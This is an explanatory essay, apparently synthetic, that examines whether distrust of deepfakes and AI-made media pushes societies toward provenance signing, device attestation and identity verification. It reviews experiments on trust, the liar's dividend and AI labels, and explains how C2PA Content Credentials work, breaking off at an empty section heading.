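# Does distrust of AI-made media lead societies to verify everyone?

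## The claim, and four things that can be verified

*Synthetic media* are images, video, sound or text made or altered with AI; a *deepfake* is synthetic media that imitates a real person or event. Software now produces both cheaply and well. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the image generators available up to October 2026 and describes tools that render legible documents, repair flaws on request and keep a face consistent across invented scenes. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference pictures and keeps five characters consistent, so one person may have made a whole set of photographs that seem to confirm one another. A deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo (2026) judges that fakes now reliably fool non-experts in low-resolution video calls and social media clips.

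Some people expect societies to respond to distrust of AI-made media by demanding proof of where every file, device and account comes from. This would take *verification infrastructure*, meaning shared technical and legal systems that let strangers check a file, a device or a person. John Fiske, then director of data protection at Meta, put this expectation more flatly than most when he led a session at Harvard in April 2023. The session notice, Harvard Kennedy School's *M-RCBG Senior Fellow-Led Study Group*, describes him as starting from the assertion that more checking of identity online was "nearly inevitable" over the next five years, a period that ends in spring 2028.

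### Where the worry began

The worry predates convincing deepfakes. In *Deep Fakes*, two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2018), began from a worst case in which anyone can cheaply fake anyone, detection tools lag and the law deters nobody. People who could not show where they were and what they said would be at greater risk, so companies would sell alibis. Chesney and Citron predicted a service they called an immutable life log. Wearable sensors would record a customer's movements, surroundings and perhaps conversations. The company would store the record in a form that nobody could alter, and arrange with social media platforms to spread the alibi quickly when a fake appeared.

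*Deep Fakes* predicts few volunteers beyond politicians, celebrities and others who depend on their reputations. Everyone else comes under pressure indirectly, without any legislature having to act. Employers may require some staff to wear trackers, partly for protection and partly because managers like to catch misconduct, much as dashboard cameras and then body cameras spread through police forces. As more people give up their privacy, the rest look as if they have something to hide, an effect the legal scholar Scott Peppet had called the "unraveling of privacy" and warned about. The holdouts lose much of their privacy anyway, because the people around them are recording.

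Police would want the resulting database. Chesney and Citron read a 2018 Supreme Court decision, *Carpenter v. United States*, as probably requiring them to get a warrant, but thought that a government with a warrant could learn more about a suspect than any earlier government could. They deduced this forecast from incentives and offered no data for it. They also allowed that widespread life logging might do more good than harm if legislation protected the databases.

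WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen*, from December 2019, moved the question from life logs to ordinary photographs. WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights, had a stake in the question because in 2013 it had helped release InformaCam, an app that signed pictures at the moment of capture so that activists could show they were genuine. For the report, its researchers held 21 interviews and compared seven tools of this kind.

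None of the developers wanted viewers to reject every unsigned picture. WITNESS answered that this could happen whatever the developers wanted. Once regulators or the public expect a tick beside a genuine image, people who cannot produce one lose credibility, and so do people who have good reason not to. One company was already building its signing technology into American police body cameras, so an officer's footage would come with proof attached and a protester's would not. Human rights workers in Yemen switched off an app's location feature completely because they feared the data would give them away.

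The same report warned against rushing out infrastructure for "a deepfakes problem that does not yet exist". That description is out of date, but the reasoning behind it has held up better: a system is easy to change before people depend on it and very hard to change afterwards.

### A chain of four links

Fiske's forecast and the two older warnings share a sequence, which is easier to test when written out:

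1. Synthetic media lowers trust in recordings, including real ones.
2. Lower trust leads people and institutions to demand proof.
3. Companies and governments build verification systems to meet that demand.
4. Those systems become compulsory, cover everyone and record legal identity.

Someone who gives each of the four links an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 41 percent, because the probabilities multiply. Societies could also end up verifying everyone for reasons that have little to do with AI. For example, a government might require identity checks to keep children off certain websites.

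Experiments can test the effect on trust. People who have seen fakes should grow more doubtful of genuine footage too, and guilty people should benefit from calling real evidence fake, which Chesney and Citron named the *liar's dividend*. This link fails if trust holds steady, falls just as fast among people who never see synthetic media, or dips and recovers. Gillmor and Stanley (2024), in *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), expect people to adjust. They point out that Photoshop has been around for decades, yet newspapers still print photographs and lawyers still use them at trial, largely because people judge a picture by who is presenting it and why.

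Doubt may not lead people to demand proof, either. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) describes two ways a society can fail when fakes are everywhere and hard to check. One is credulity, in which people believe convincing fabrications, and the other is cynicism, in which they believe nothing, including true evidence. Cynics have no reason to ask for proof they won't believe. So the evidence to look for is behaviour, such as editors or banks rejecting files that lack proof, or viewers opening a file's history when one is available.

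Audiences may also settle for something cheaper. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, expects that it will be "more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", and has suggested that camera makers sign pictures at capture. In the same post, as Engadget's *Instagram chief* reported it, he told creators that raw, unflattering images would be how they prove they are real. That needs no infrastructure at all. (It may not last, since a generator can make unflattering pictures too.)

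Dates and stated reasons matter most in judging why someone built a system. A system supports the claim if engineers designed it after deepfakes spread, for a buyer who names deepfakes as the problem. InformaCam counts a little against the claim, because activists wanted signed footage about four years before the word "deepfake" was in use. Stated reasons deserve some suspicion, because AI is a fashionable justification.

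The final link combines three conditions that don't always occur together. A law may require a check that only banks perform, and a check may cover everyone without recording names. Compulsion can also be informal. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that publishes the main standard for signed media, describes adoption as opt-in, but its explainer answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media that lack C2PA records.

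In *Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes*, Khachaturov, Schnyder and Mullins (2025) call on governments to make platforms verify the government identity of any user whose reach passes a threshold, because of deepfakes and AI-written misinformation. They would let small accounts stay pseudonymous and they oppose blanket real-name policies, so their scheme would be compulsory and tied to identity but not universal.

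### What a check can establish

People use "verification" to mean four things. A *provenance* check uses a file's recorded history to establish what made the file, when, and how it was edited. *Device attestation* is a cryptographic statement by a phone or computer maker that a device is genuine and runs approved software. *Proof of personhood* is evidence that a real, distinct human is behind an account or request, without necessarily identifying them. A *legal identity* check ties a file or an account to the name on a government document.

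Official definitions can blur these distinctions. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) includes verifying "the identity of the signer" in its definition of media authentication. Under the C2PA standard, the signer is normally a camera or a piece of software, although "identity" sounds like a person's name.

All four jobs can use the same few cryptographic tools. To make a *signature*, software computes a *hash* of the file, a long number that changes if even one bit of the file does, and then combines the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that it hasn't changed since.

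The mathematics of a signature does not establish who holds the key. That requires a *certificate*, a signed statement from an *issuer* that the key belongs to a particular device, company or person. Secure websites already use certificates. According to an older C2PA explainer, the issuer verifies that an applicant controls a web address before certifying it. A checking tool uses a *trust list* to determine which issuers to accept. Any organisation can join the C2PA's list if it runs an issuing service that meets the coalition's policy (C2PA, 2025). Whoever keeps such a list has real power, because a valid signature is of little use if its certificate comes from an unlisted issuer.

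*Linkability* is the ability to tell that two signatures, visits or checks came from the same person or device. If one key signs every picture a phone takes, anyone who learns the owner of one picture learns the owner of them all. WITNESS compares this with the nearly invisible yellow dots that most colour laser printers add to each page, which identify the printer. WITNESS says such dots helped lead investigators in 2017 to Reality Winner, who had leaked a document on Russian interference in the 2016 American election.

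A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the usual classroom example, a colour-blind man holds two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks a friend whether he swapped them. A friend who sees the colours is always right, while one who is bluffing is right half the time and has about a one-in-a-million chance of giving twenty correct answers in a row. After enough correct answers, the man is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. Software can similarly let a person prove that she holds a valid credential without showing which one.

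### One protest video, four checks

Suppose a woman at a protest films a police officer striking a man, blurs the bystanders' faces, and posts the clip under an invented name.

A provenance check lets viewers see that a camera app recorded a clip at a stated time, that an editing program blurred part of the picture, and that nobody has altered the file since. The C2PA's explainer describes a similar case, in which a human rights group removes information about the person filming and the record still verifies. The person's name need not appear, because the core standard leaves out human identity. The time, place and camera model might appear, and they could be enough to identify someone who stood on a particular corner at a particular minute. All the capture tools that WITNESS compared in 2019 gathered location data.

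Device attestation also verifies that the footage came from a genuine phone. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) explains how Google does this for photographs on its Pixel 10. A security chip in the phone generates the signing key. Before certifying the key, Google's issuing service confirms that the request comes from a real device running an approved version of Android and a registered camera app. It doesn't ask for a user account. Each key signs only one image, so nobody can use it to link a protest picture to holiday pictures the same woman posts under her own name.

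The scheme they describe has some gaps. It covers JPEG photographs, so her video would need equivalent treatment. Google also promises not to log data such as IP addresses that could tie a certificate to a user, but that protection depends on Google keeping its word, while the single-use keys rely on mathematics. A forger could still play a fake on a good monitor and film it with a genuine phone, which Gillmor and Stanley call the "analog hole".

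Proof of personhood applies to the account, not the clip. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues propose that a trusted body, perhaps a tax authority, issue at most one digital credential to each person. The woman would give the platform a zero-knowledge proof that she holds one, and the platform would see a pseudonym that works only there. It could limit her to one verified account, and keep her out if it banned her, without learning her name. The tax authority would know her name but could not see where she had used the credential, even if it and the platform compared records.

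A legal identity check gives her name to at least the platform. Under Khachaturov and colleagues' scheme, her obscure account would start out fully pseudonymous, but a single post that spreads past the threshold moves an account up a tier retroactively. The faster her footage spread, the sooner she would have to hand over a government document. The platform would keep her name private, which protects her from a mob but much less from police with a court order. She could also sign the file by name. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion*, a specification that extends the C2PA standard, ties a named person to a file in a way the signer cannot later disown.

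A viewer with all four results would know who filmed the clip, when and on what device, but not what happened before the recording began. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of misinformation law, makes the same point about provenance tools, which establish a file's source and integrity but not whether it is true. The legal identity check exposes the woman more than the other three do and adds the least information about the clip, though a named witness can answer questions in court.

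### Three positions

One camp holds that verification is necessary and that engineers can build it safely. Adler and colleagues, some of whom worked for AI companies, argue that AI-run accounts are becoming both hard to distinguish from people and cheap to multiply, which defeats older defences such as CAPTCHA puzzles. They warn that without private verification tools, institutions under pressure may fall back on systems that link a person's legal identity to a complete record of their online activity. This argument depends on institutions choosing the private tool once it exists, and a company that profits from knowing its users may not. The paper also lists unsolved problems, including equal access and the power of whoever issues the credentials.

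Civil liberties groups tend to expect the same systems to lead to surveillance and control. Gillmor and Stanley imagine a talented teenager writing an editing program at home. Nobody would know whether to trust its signature, so people would trust only a few large vendors such as Adobe, Microsoft and Apple. If trusted editing happens only on those companies' servers, police may obtain footage of their own violence before the person who filmed it releases it. In January 2022 WITNESS, which had co-chaired the C2PA's task force on threats and harms, cautioned that companies building on the standard could still demand individual identifiers. Such a system can shut people out even if it catches few fakes.

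Others would say that AI is mostly not the cause, and some of Fiske's own work supports them. In *Identity Assurance in an Era of Digital Disruption*, Fiske argues that generative AI has changed the balance of risk and benefit in an anonymous internet, but he also says that pressure for identity checks had been building for five years, since well before ChatGPT. According to Identity Week, the uses he stressed at a 2025 industry conference included age checks for young people, fraud in online marketplaces and the recovery of stolen accounts, all of which could justify identity checks even without deepfakes. AI could still speed up a change that it did not start. Adler and colleagues want services to reconsider their confidence in selfie-based identity checks because AI can now spoof them, and the likeliest replacements require more from people.

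## What fakes do to trust, and what people do next

To test whether synthetic media lowers trust, researchers usually show a fake to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups' trust in something else. The effects tend to be small and to vary by country. *False failures, real distrust* compared distrust of government between people in the United States and Singapore who watched a deepfake of an infrastructure failure and a control group. American viewers averaged 3.48 for distrust, against 3.19 for the control group. That gap of 0.24 standard deviations is enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 59th percentile. In Singapore the averages were 2.46 and 2.51, too close to tell apart. Even the American result is shaky, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty-five, and it concerns trust in government, not in recordings.

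Doubt about real pictures is more relevant to the claim. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article about protests in California, from a news site written by academics. Readers saw either a news agency's photograph, with or without a credit, or a closely matched AI image, with or without a label. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47.2 percent later said it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8 percent for the unlabelled AI image, so readers could not tell the two apart.

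Readers could answer only yes or no, so some of the 47 percent were probably guessing. A single survey also can't show how much such doubt has grown. Readers who thought the picture was synthetic were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up for the site's newsletter, even when the picture was real. But people who already distrust the news may be quicker to suspect its photographs, and because researchers can't assign beliefs at random, it is hard to tell whether the suspicion itself reduced sign-ups.

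Viewers also judge authenticity by poor clues. In an experiment for *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), 126 of the participants who watched a video with reduced visual clarity thought it had been digitally altered, compared with 22 of those who watched the clear version. Average credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Across the whole sample, people who believed the video was altered tended to find it less credible, but the correlation was only moderate (−0.25, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This casts doubt on Mosseri's idea that raw, unflattering pictures will reassure people. It is a more serious problem for protesters, whose shaky phone footage may be doubted even when it is real.

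People's suspicion of an item also depends on what they think surrounds it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which everyone read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Most social media feeds are now that kind of mixture. I think this supports the first link better than any single exposure to a deepfake does, because it suggests that doubt comes from knowing fakes are around.

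### Calling real evidence fake

A politician caught on the record can exploit that doubt, and the benefit of doing so is called the liar's dividend. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes*, the political scientists Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) report that politicians gain public support by falsely calling real scandals fake, and that the gain is not limited to voters of one party. They ran five online experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, with a total of 15,287 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians had made an embarrassing or insensitive statement. Two of the politicians were from each party, and none was still active.

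Some participants then saw no response from the politician. Others saw a rebuttal that the researchers had written, which either stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days or blamed political opponents for spreading lies. Everyone then rated statements such as "I would vote for the politician".

Among participants who had read about the scandal as text, the rebuttal that stressed uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across the experiments, and the one that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, a single short statement cut the share of participants who opposed the politician from about 44 percent to between 32 and 34 percent.

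The rebuttals worked less well against video than against text. Two of the experiments also showed the scandals as clips, to 3,467 people. In February 2021 neither rebuttal helped the politician. In November 2022 blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but stressing uncertainty still did not help, so only one of the four video tests found a dividend. The researchers could not determine why the later result differed. More people knew about deepfakes by then (the share who had never heard of them had dropped from 22 to 8 percent), but the second round also came just after an election, when voters were readier to take sides. Wording may also explain part of the gap between text and video. After a clip, the politician claimed that someone had made a deepfake, which is harder to believe than a plain denial of a written story.

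A newer experiment found a liar's dividend for video too. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed participants footage of one of two potentially scandalous incidents, followed by either the politician's false claim that it was a deepfake or an apology. Participants rated the politicians who lied as better leaders than those who apologized. An apology confirms the scandal, however, so lying may look better here than it would compared with silence, the usual comparison in the American experiments. Both this result and the American ones also date from before or around the time some of the best current video fakes appeared, and I expect the protection that video gave against such lies in 2021 to keep shrinking.

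It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. In the American experiments, politicians who alleged fakery did better than those who apologised or stayed silent, but the researchers could conclude only that they did at least as well as those who simply denied the story, which politicians have always been able to do. The false claims did not consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, and they generally did not change trust in the media. Some participants evidently backed the politician while still accepting that the story was true. Signed footage would not change their minds, so a liar's dividend can exist without creating any demand for proof.

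### Readers who went back to their newspaper

People who lose trust may turn to names they already know rather than to technical proof. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, measured the appeal of a known name in a field experiment with Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025 the newspaper invited readers to take a short picture quiz, and 17,199 did, 94 percent of them subscribers. About half saw three pairs of pictures and tried to pick out the AI-generated ones. The others saw news photographs and tried to name the country where each was taken. Readers got 28 percent of the AI questions right, compared with 88 percent of the geography questions.

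Failing the AI quiz raised people's concern about disinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, although the average was already about 5.6 out of 6. Trust fell for every outlet and platform in the survey, by roughly 0.05 standard deviations. (Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) had put the fall at 0.1 in an earlier version of the paper.) The newspaper's own trust rating fell by only about 0.02 points, from 2.9 out of 3.

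Among the roughly 6,000 of these readers whose browsing the researchers could track, the AI quiz raised daily visits to the newspaper's pages by 2.5 percent over the first three days, a rate of about one extra visit per reader every nine days. After the fifth day the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. But five months later the share of readers still subscribing was 1.1 percentage points higher in the AI quiz group, which cut cancellations by about a third.

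Campante and colleagues explain why readers might trust a newspaper less and yet read it more. In their model, readers want accurate information, and each outlet has a variance that measures how far its reports tend to stray from the truth. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of an ordinary outlet, but only αΔ to that of a newspaper that is good at checking pictures, where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose the newspaper starts with a variance of 1 and a social media feed with a variance of 2. If Δ is 2 and α is 0.25, the newspaper's variance rises to 1.5 and the feed's to 4. The newspaper has become less reliable, but the gap between their variances has grown from 1 to 2.5, so a reader who wants accuracy has more reason to choose the newspaper.

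The quiz produced a brief rise in attention and a modest gain in loyalty, both among people who already read the paper a lot. Heavy readers, who averaged about eleven visits a day, added roughly a quarter of a visit, and light readers added nothing. Readers' stated willingness to pay did not change, and they did not click on more articles about AI. In February 2026, the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found that the AI quiz had no effect on concern or trust.

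The experiment does not show that readers prefer a trusted newspaper to technical proof, because it did not offer them a signed photograph or a tool for checking one. The same team ran a second experiment in September and October 2025, emailing some of about 150,000 subscribers an article that taught them to spot deepfake videos. Its registration, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), lists browsing and subscribing as the main outcomes, so it is not designed to compare trusted newspapers with technical proof either.

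The experiment shows that a society can respond to fakes without every reader demanding proof of every file. A reader who trusts the newspaper can leave the checking to its picture desk, much as Gillmor and Stanley predicted, but the desk still has to do it. In an extension of the model, outlets choose how much to spend on keeping α low, and they generally spend more when there is more misinformation. The demand for proof that the second link requires may therefore come from editors, who handle far more unfamiliar pictures than any one reader and face worse consequences for mistakes.

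### What labels do to true and false posts

Most people would see provenance information as a small label or icon beside a picture. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated pictures and videos in a mock Twitter feed, then rated the same posts again with a panel showing each item's history. The panel followed the design of Content Credentials, the signed provenance records that the C2PA standard attaches to files. Two of the five researchers worked for Adobe, which helped found the C2PA, so the unflattering results deserve some extra weight.

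The panel worked best on composites, which are deceptive pictures assembled from two or more sources. Trust in these fell by 0.65 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and people judged the accompanying claim more accurately. The researchers also gave some posts an incomplete or invalid record, as would happen if software mishandled the records or someone tampered with them. The average changes in trust were as follows.

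| Record shown in the panel | Posts with true claims | Posts with false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, in a feed with no broken records | +0.05 (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.24 |
| Valid, in a feed that also had broken records | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

A valid record on its own barely raised trust in true posts. It helped a little when other posts in the feed had broken records, presumably because people then had something to compare it with. An invalid record lowered trust in true posts six times as much as a valid one raised it. Participants treated a fault in the record as a fault in the picture. Each kind of broken record appeared on only a few posts (two posts had incomplete ones), and looking at a post a second time can change its rating by itself, so the exact sizes may not carry over to a real feed. The direction of the effect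 worries me more than its size, because real platforms will damage the records of many genuine posts.

WITNESS feared that viewers would come to distrust real footage that has no tick. This experiment could not test that, because every post in the second round carried an indicator. The closest evidence comes from the incomplete record, which cut trust in true posts by about half a point.

Labels that mark AI content have a different side effect from labels that vouch for genuine content. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 social media posts. The posts combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated images, in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on every AI image, and the last saw labels that were wrong for a third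 of the posts.

The labels did part of what lawmakers hope for, raising the rate at which participants rejected false claims that came with AI images from 82.1 to 84.9 percent. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims that came with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims that came with ordinary photographs. Participants seem to have read "AI-generated" as "false" and a missing label as "true", although the label describes only how the image was made.

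Höltervennhoff and colleagues checked whether labels improved judgement overall using *d′ = z(H) − z(F)*, where *H* is the share of true claims a person accepts, *F* is the share of false claims they accept, and *z* converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A score of zero means that the person can't tell true from false. People who saw no labels averaged 0.47 and people who saw labels averaged 0.41. For someone who accepts half of all true claims, those scores mean accepting about 32 percent of false claims without labels and about 34 percent with them. The loss is tiny and only just passes the usual statistical threshold, but it is disappointing that the labels left people no better at telling true from false.

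As this pattern suggests, wrong labels misled people. Participants who saw the faulty labels kept relying on them, so they accepted more false claims when the labels had missed an AI image. A forger who avoids the labelling system therefore gains some extra credibility. Psychologists had already found that when some items carry fact-checking warnings, people give the rest more credit, and they called this the *implied truth effect*. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

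*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a randomly chosen sample of British adults, which represents the population better than a panel of volunteers. Half of the participants saw a written article with an AI label, and half saw it without one. The label made the article seem less accurate but had few wider effects.

People can also believe a label and still be persuaded by the message. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labeled as written by either AI or a human expert. Most believed the label, and the messages moved their views by almost 10 points whichever label they saw. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* reports experiments with similar results for video. *Unspectacular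 Feed* (2026), which reviews this research, finds that a label saying only that a post is AI-made lowers belief in misleading posts but barely changes whether people intend to engage with them. Labels that warn of possible harm do more to discourage sharing.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys show plenty of distrust, but AI is only one possible cause. For the latest Digital News Report, by the Reuters Institute (2026) at Oxford, YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The share who trust the news has fallen to 37 percent, the lowest since the series began in 2015, and trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. In the United States only 25 percent trust most news most of the time, and worldwide 62 percent worry about fake news, according to Africa Eco News' *Global trust in news falls to lowest level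 since 2015*. YouGov interviewed people online in January and February, with quotas for age and gender (Tobitt (2026), *Publishing trends for 2026*), so the sample probably misses people who are rarely online.

Trust in news also differs from trust in recordings. Someone can think newspapers are biased and still believe every photograph they print. According to a summary by iMEdD Lab, a Greek journalism organisation, the report's explanation is that people are worried about the information environment in general, while their trust in particular news brands has held up better. It also mentions a broader distrust of social and political institutions. Synthetic media fits within the first explanation but doesn't account for all of it.

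The most quotable figures on deepfakes come from companies with something to sell. In March 2026 iProov's *74% of respondents would switch banks for deepfake protection* reported a survey of 2,000 people in Britain and the United States. Of those surveyed, 48 percent said they now question the authenticity of "almost everything" they see online, and 74 percent said they would switch banks if a competitor guaranteed protection against deepfake fraud. To use government services, 43 percent would prefer a face scan on their phone and 30 percent an appointment in person.

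iProov sells face scans for identity checks. That doesn't make its numbers false, but the company chose what to ask and which answers to put in a headline, and it profits if banks believe that customers are about to leave. The banking question has a flaw that would matter whoever asked it. It offers a guarantee against fraud, which no bank can honestly give, and it doesn't ask people to weigh that against the trouble of moving an account or handing over a scan of their face. I'm surprised that a quarter of respondents turned it down. Only 14 percent of people aged 65 or over said they would switch immediately, against 41 percent of those aged 25 to 34.

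The 48 percent figure has a similar problem. A person who questioned almost everything online could hardly use the internet, so most of these respondents probably mean that they feel uneasy. Unease may lead them to accept new checks that a bank or website introduces, but it is poor evidence that they would seek out such checks, let alone pay for them or give up privacy.

### From worry to use

The experiments are better evidence of how much worry leads to action, and so far they show little effect. The Munich quiz left readers clearly more worried, but they visited the newspaper only slightly more often for a few days and were not willing to pay more for it. They already liked the newspaper and could open it with one tap, whereas a checking tool takes more effort and is usually unfamiliar.

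A photo credit is about the simplest provenance tool, since it sits directly under the picture and takes the reader no effort to use. In the British experiment by Adena and colleagues, adding the agency's credit to a real photograph lowered the share of readers who took it for AI only from 47.2 to 42.9 percent, even though the photographer's name was on the page. Readers spent over a minute and a half on the article on average, so they weren't just skimming. They may have missed the credit or not believed it, and a cryptographic signature behind an icon could fail in the same ways.

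In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7 percent of the participants who had seen AI labels wanted them on real platforms, and 13.5 percent were against. Yet 67.3 percent of those who had seen only correct labels thought they had noticed unlabelled AI images. The question was leading, as the researchers admit. Still, many people seem to want a labelling system that they already expect to fail, and supporting one takes no effort.

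*Echoes of Doubt* offers one reason for the gap between worry and action. People are very concerned about misinformation online but come across it less often than is commonly assumed. Someone who worries about fakes in general may go for weeks without seeing a picture that seems worth checking. On that account, the people most likely to use a tool are those facing a specific decision with money or reputation at stake, such as a bank clerk looking at a passport photograph or an editor looking at a stranger's video. What they stand to lose from a mistake would predict their behaviour better than a general fear of deepfakes.

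No experiment here gave worried people a working verification tool and counted how many opened it a month later, which would settle the matter. The closest evidence comes from Feng and colleagues' participants, who wrote comments after using the provenance panel. The panel gave them a history to read and think about, but many wanted a quicker way to judge credibility at a glance.

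## Content Credentials: signing photographs, video and sound

Content Credentials are the industry's main attempt at something viewers can take in at a glance. A website or app can show the signed record as an icon that viewers can open for details. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies founded the C2PA in February 2021, and it published the first version of its standard in January 2022. According to Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication*, part of the design came from a Microsoft research team that wanted to certify genuine news reports, videos and transcripts as they passed from publisher to viewer. The same records were later used to disclose AI output.

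The backers of Content Credentials say it is needed because media is now easy to fake. C2PA describes its goal as tackling the "extraordinary challenge of trusting media" now that powerful editing techniques are widely available. Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI* (2024) promoted the standard seven weeks before an American election as an answer to a "boom time for viral deepfakes". The dates and stated reasons support the claim that distrust of AI produces verification systems. Companies also see other uses for the standard. Microsoft's researchers mention fraud prevention and risk management inside organisations, and a signature can protect a photographer from impersonators.

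### How a photograph gets its record

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard. The camera writes a set of *assertions*, which are statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time of capture and a hash of the picture. It then lists the hashes of all the assertions in a short document called the *claim*, and signs the claim with its secret key. The assertions, the claim, the signature and the camera's certificate together make up the manifest, which the camera stores inside the picture file.

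Let *P* be the picture, *H* the hash function, *a₁* the assertion that holds *H(P)*, and *a₂* to *aₙ* the other assertions. The claim is *C = (H(a₁), …, H(aₙ))* and the signature is *s = Sign(C)*. Changing one pixel changes *H(P)*, so the picture no longer matches *a₁*. A forger who rewrites *a₁* to fit changes *H(a₁)*, so *a₁* no longer matches the claim. Rewriting the claim makes the signature invalid, and the forger can't sign the new claim as the camera without the camera's secret key.

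The camera can also get a timestamp from an outside service. The service signs *H(s)* together with the current time, which shows that the signature existed by then. Certificates expire, so a checking tool may have to confirm years later that the camera signed while its certificate was still valid.

At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture in Photoshop. The camera's hash no longer matches the cropped version, so Photoshop adds a second manifest with a new hash and a list of edits, signs it with Adobe's certificate, and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history. Each later program can do the same. But the history includes only what these programs record. If the editor generates an image of a flooded car with an AI tool and pastes its pixels into the picture, an editing program may record the paste but not where the pixels came from.

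A reader's checking tool then looks for a signed manifest in the file. It confirms that the signature is mathematically valid and that the signer's certificate traces back to an issuer on the trust list, then computes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The same steps work for video and sound, because software can hash any sequence of bytes, but support for them has been slower to arrive. The service described in Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* still covered only photographs in December 2026.

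### What a valid signature proves

If all three checks succeed, the reader knows that nobody has altered the signed parts of the file since the holder of an approved key signed it. The assertions could still be false, and the signature would be just as valid if the photographer had asked a neighbour to pose on the roof of a car. Microsoft's researchers add that anyone with a working certificate can strip a manifest and sign a new one with whatever statements they like. Readers therefore rely on the signer's honesty and competence, much as they rely on a newspaper's reputation.

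Sony uses a depth check to catch forgers who photograph a screen. The check can verify that the camera captured a three-dimensional subject and not a flat display. This helps against the simplest version of the trick, but not against a scene staged with actors.

In *C2PA and media authentication*, Epstein warns investigators and lawyers that a missing manifest does not show whether a file is AI-made, because people can easily strip manifests and much software never writes them. Microsoft's researchers expect most files to lack a manifest until the standard is more common.

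### Who signs, and what happens on the way to the viewer

By late 2026, most of the big camera makers, including Leica, Canon, Sony and Nikon, had put the standard into some of their professional or enthusiast models. Google's Pixel 10 signs photographs taken with its standard camera app, and Photoshop and some AI image generators add records to their output. Epstein says AI tools are now the most common users, so a system that began as a way to vouch for real news mostly labels synthetic pictures. However, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only 18 percent of the AI image generators surveyed used C2PA-style labelling, and 38 percent had adequate watermarks.

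Governments have started using signed records too. In October 2026 the British government announced a trial on some of its official content because AI media is "becoming indistinguishable from reality", according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*. Nobody has to look at the records, although some laws described in a later section now push companies to attach them.

Apple (2026) introduced a separate system, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. The camera sensor signs the raw data, and Apple's servers develop it into a reference picture that nobody can alter. Viewers can then compare this picture with the published version. The feature is opt-in. Apple did not offer it in China at launch, citing regulatory requirements, and users in the European Union could view reference pictures but not take them.

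Signing at the sensor gives other software less opportunity to insert a fake before the photo is signed. But it moves trust from a shared list of issuers to one company, as InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) points out. Developers discussing the design online objected that the camera can still sign a photograph of a screen, and that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

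Files often reach viewers with their signed records missing or broken. C2PA acknowledges in its security guidance that the standard doesn't protect against someone removing a manifest completely. A screenshot leaves the manifest out, and some social media sites remove it when a user uploads a file. A site can also break a record by compressing or converting a picture. Nemecek and colleagues explain that this changes the picture's hash even if the picture looks identical, so a tool that checks the hash will report a mismatch.

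A social media company that shrinks uploaded pictures can therefore strip the record or leave a broken one, which made people distrust true posts in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. It could also check the record at upload, then sign a new one that lists its own changes. Microsoft's researchers recommend that platforms explore this last option and let users download the complete history. The researchers found that platforms take "vastly different approaches" to displaying records, so users who find one still have to learn each site's version.

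### The pug in the cockpit

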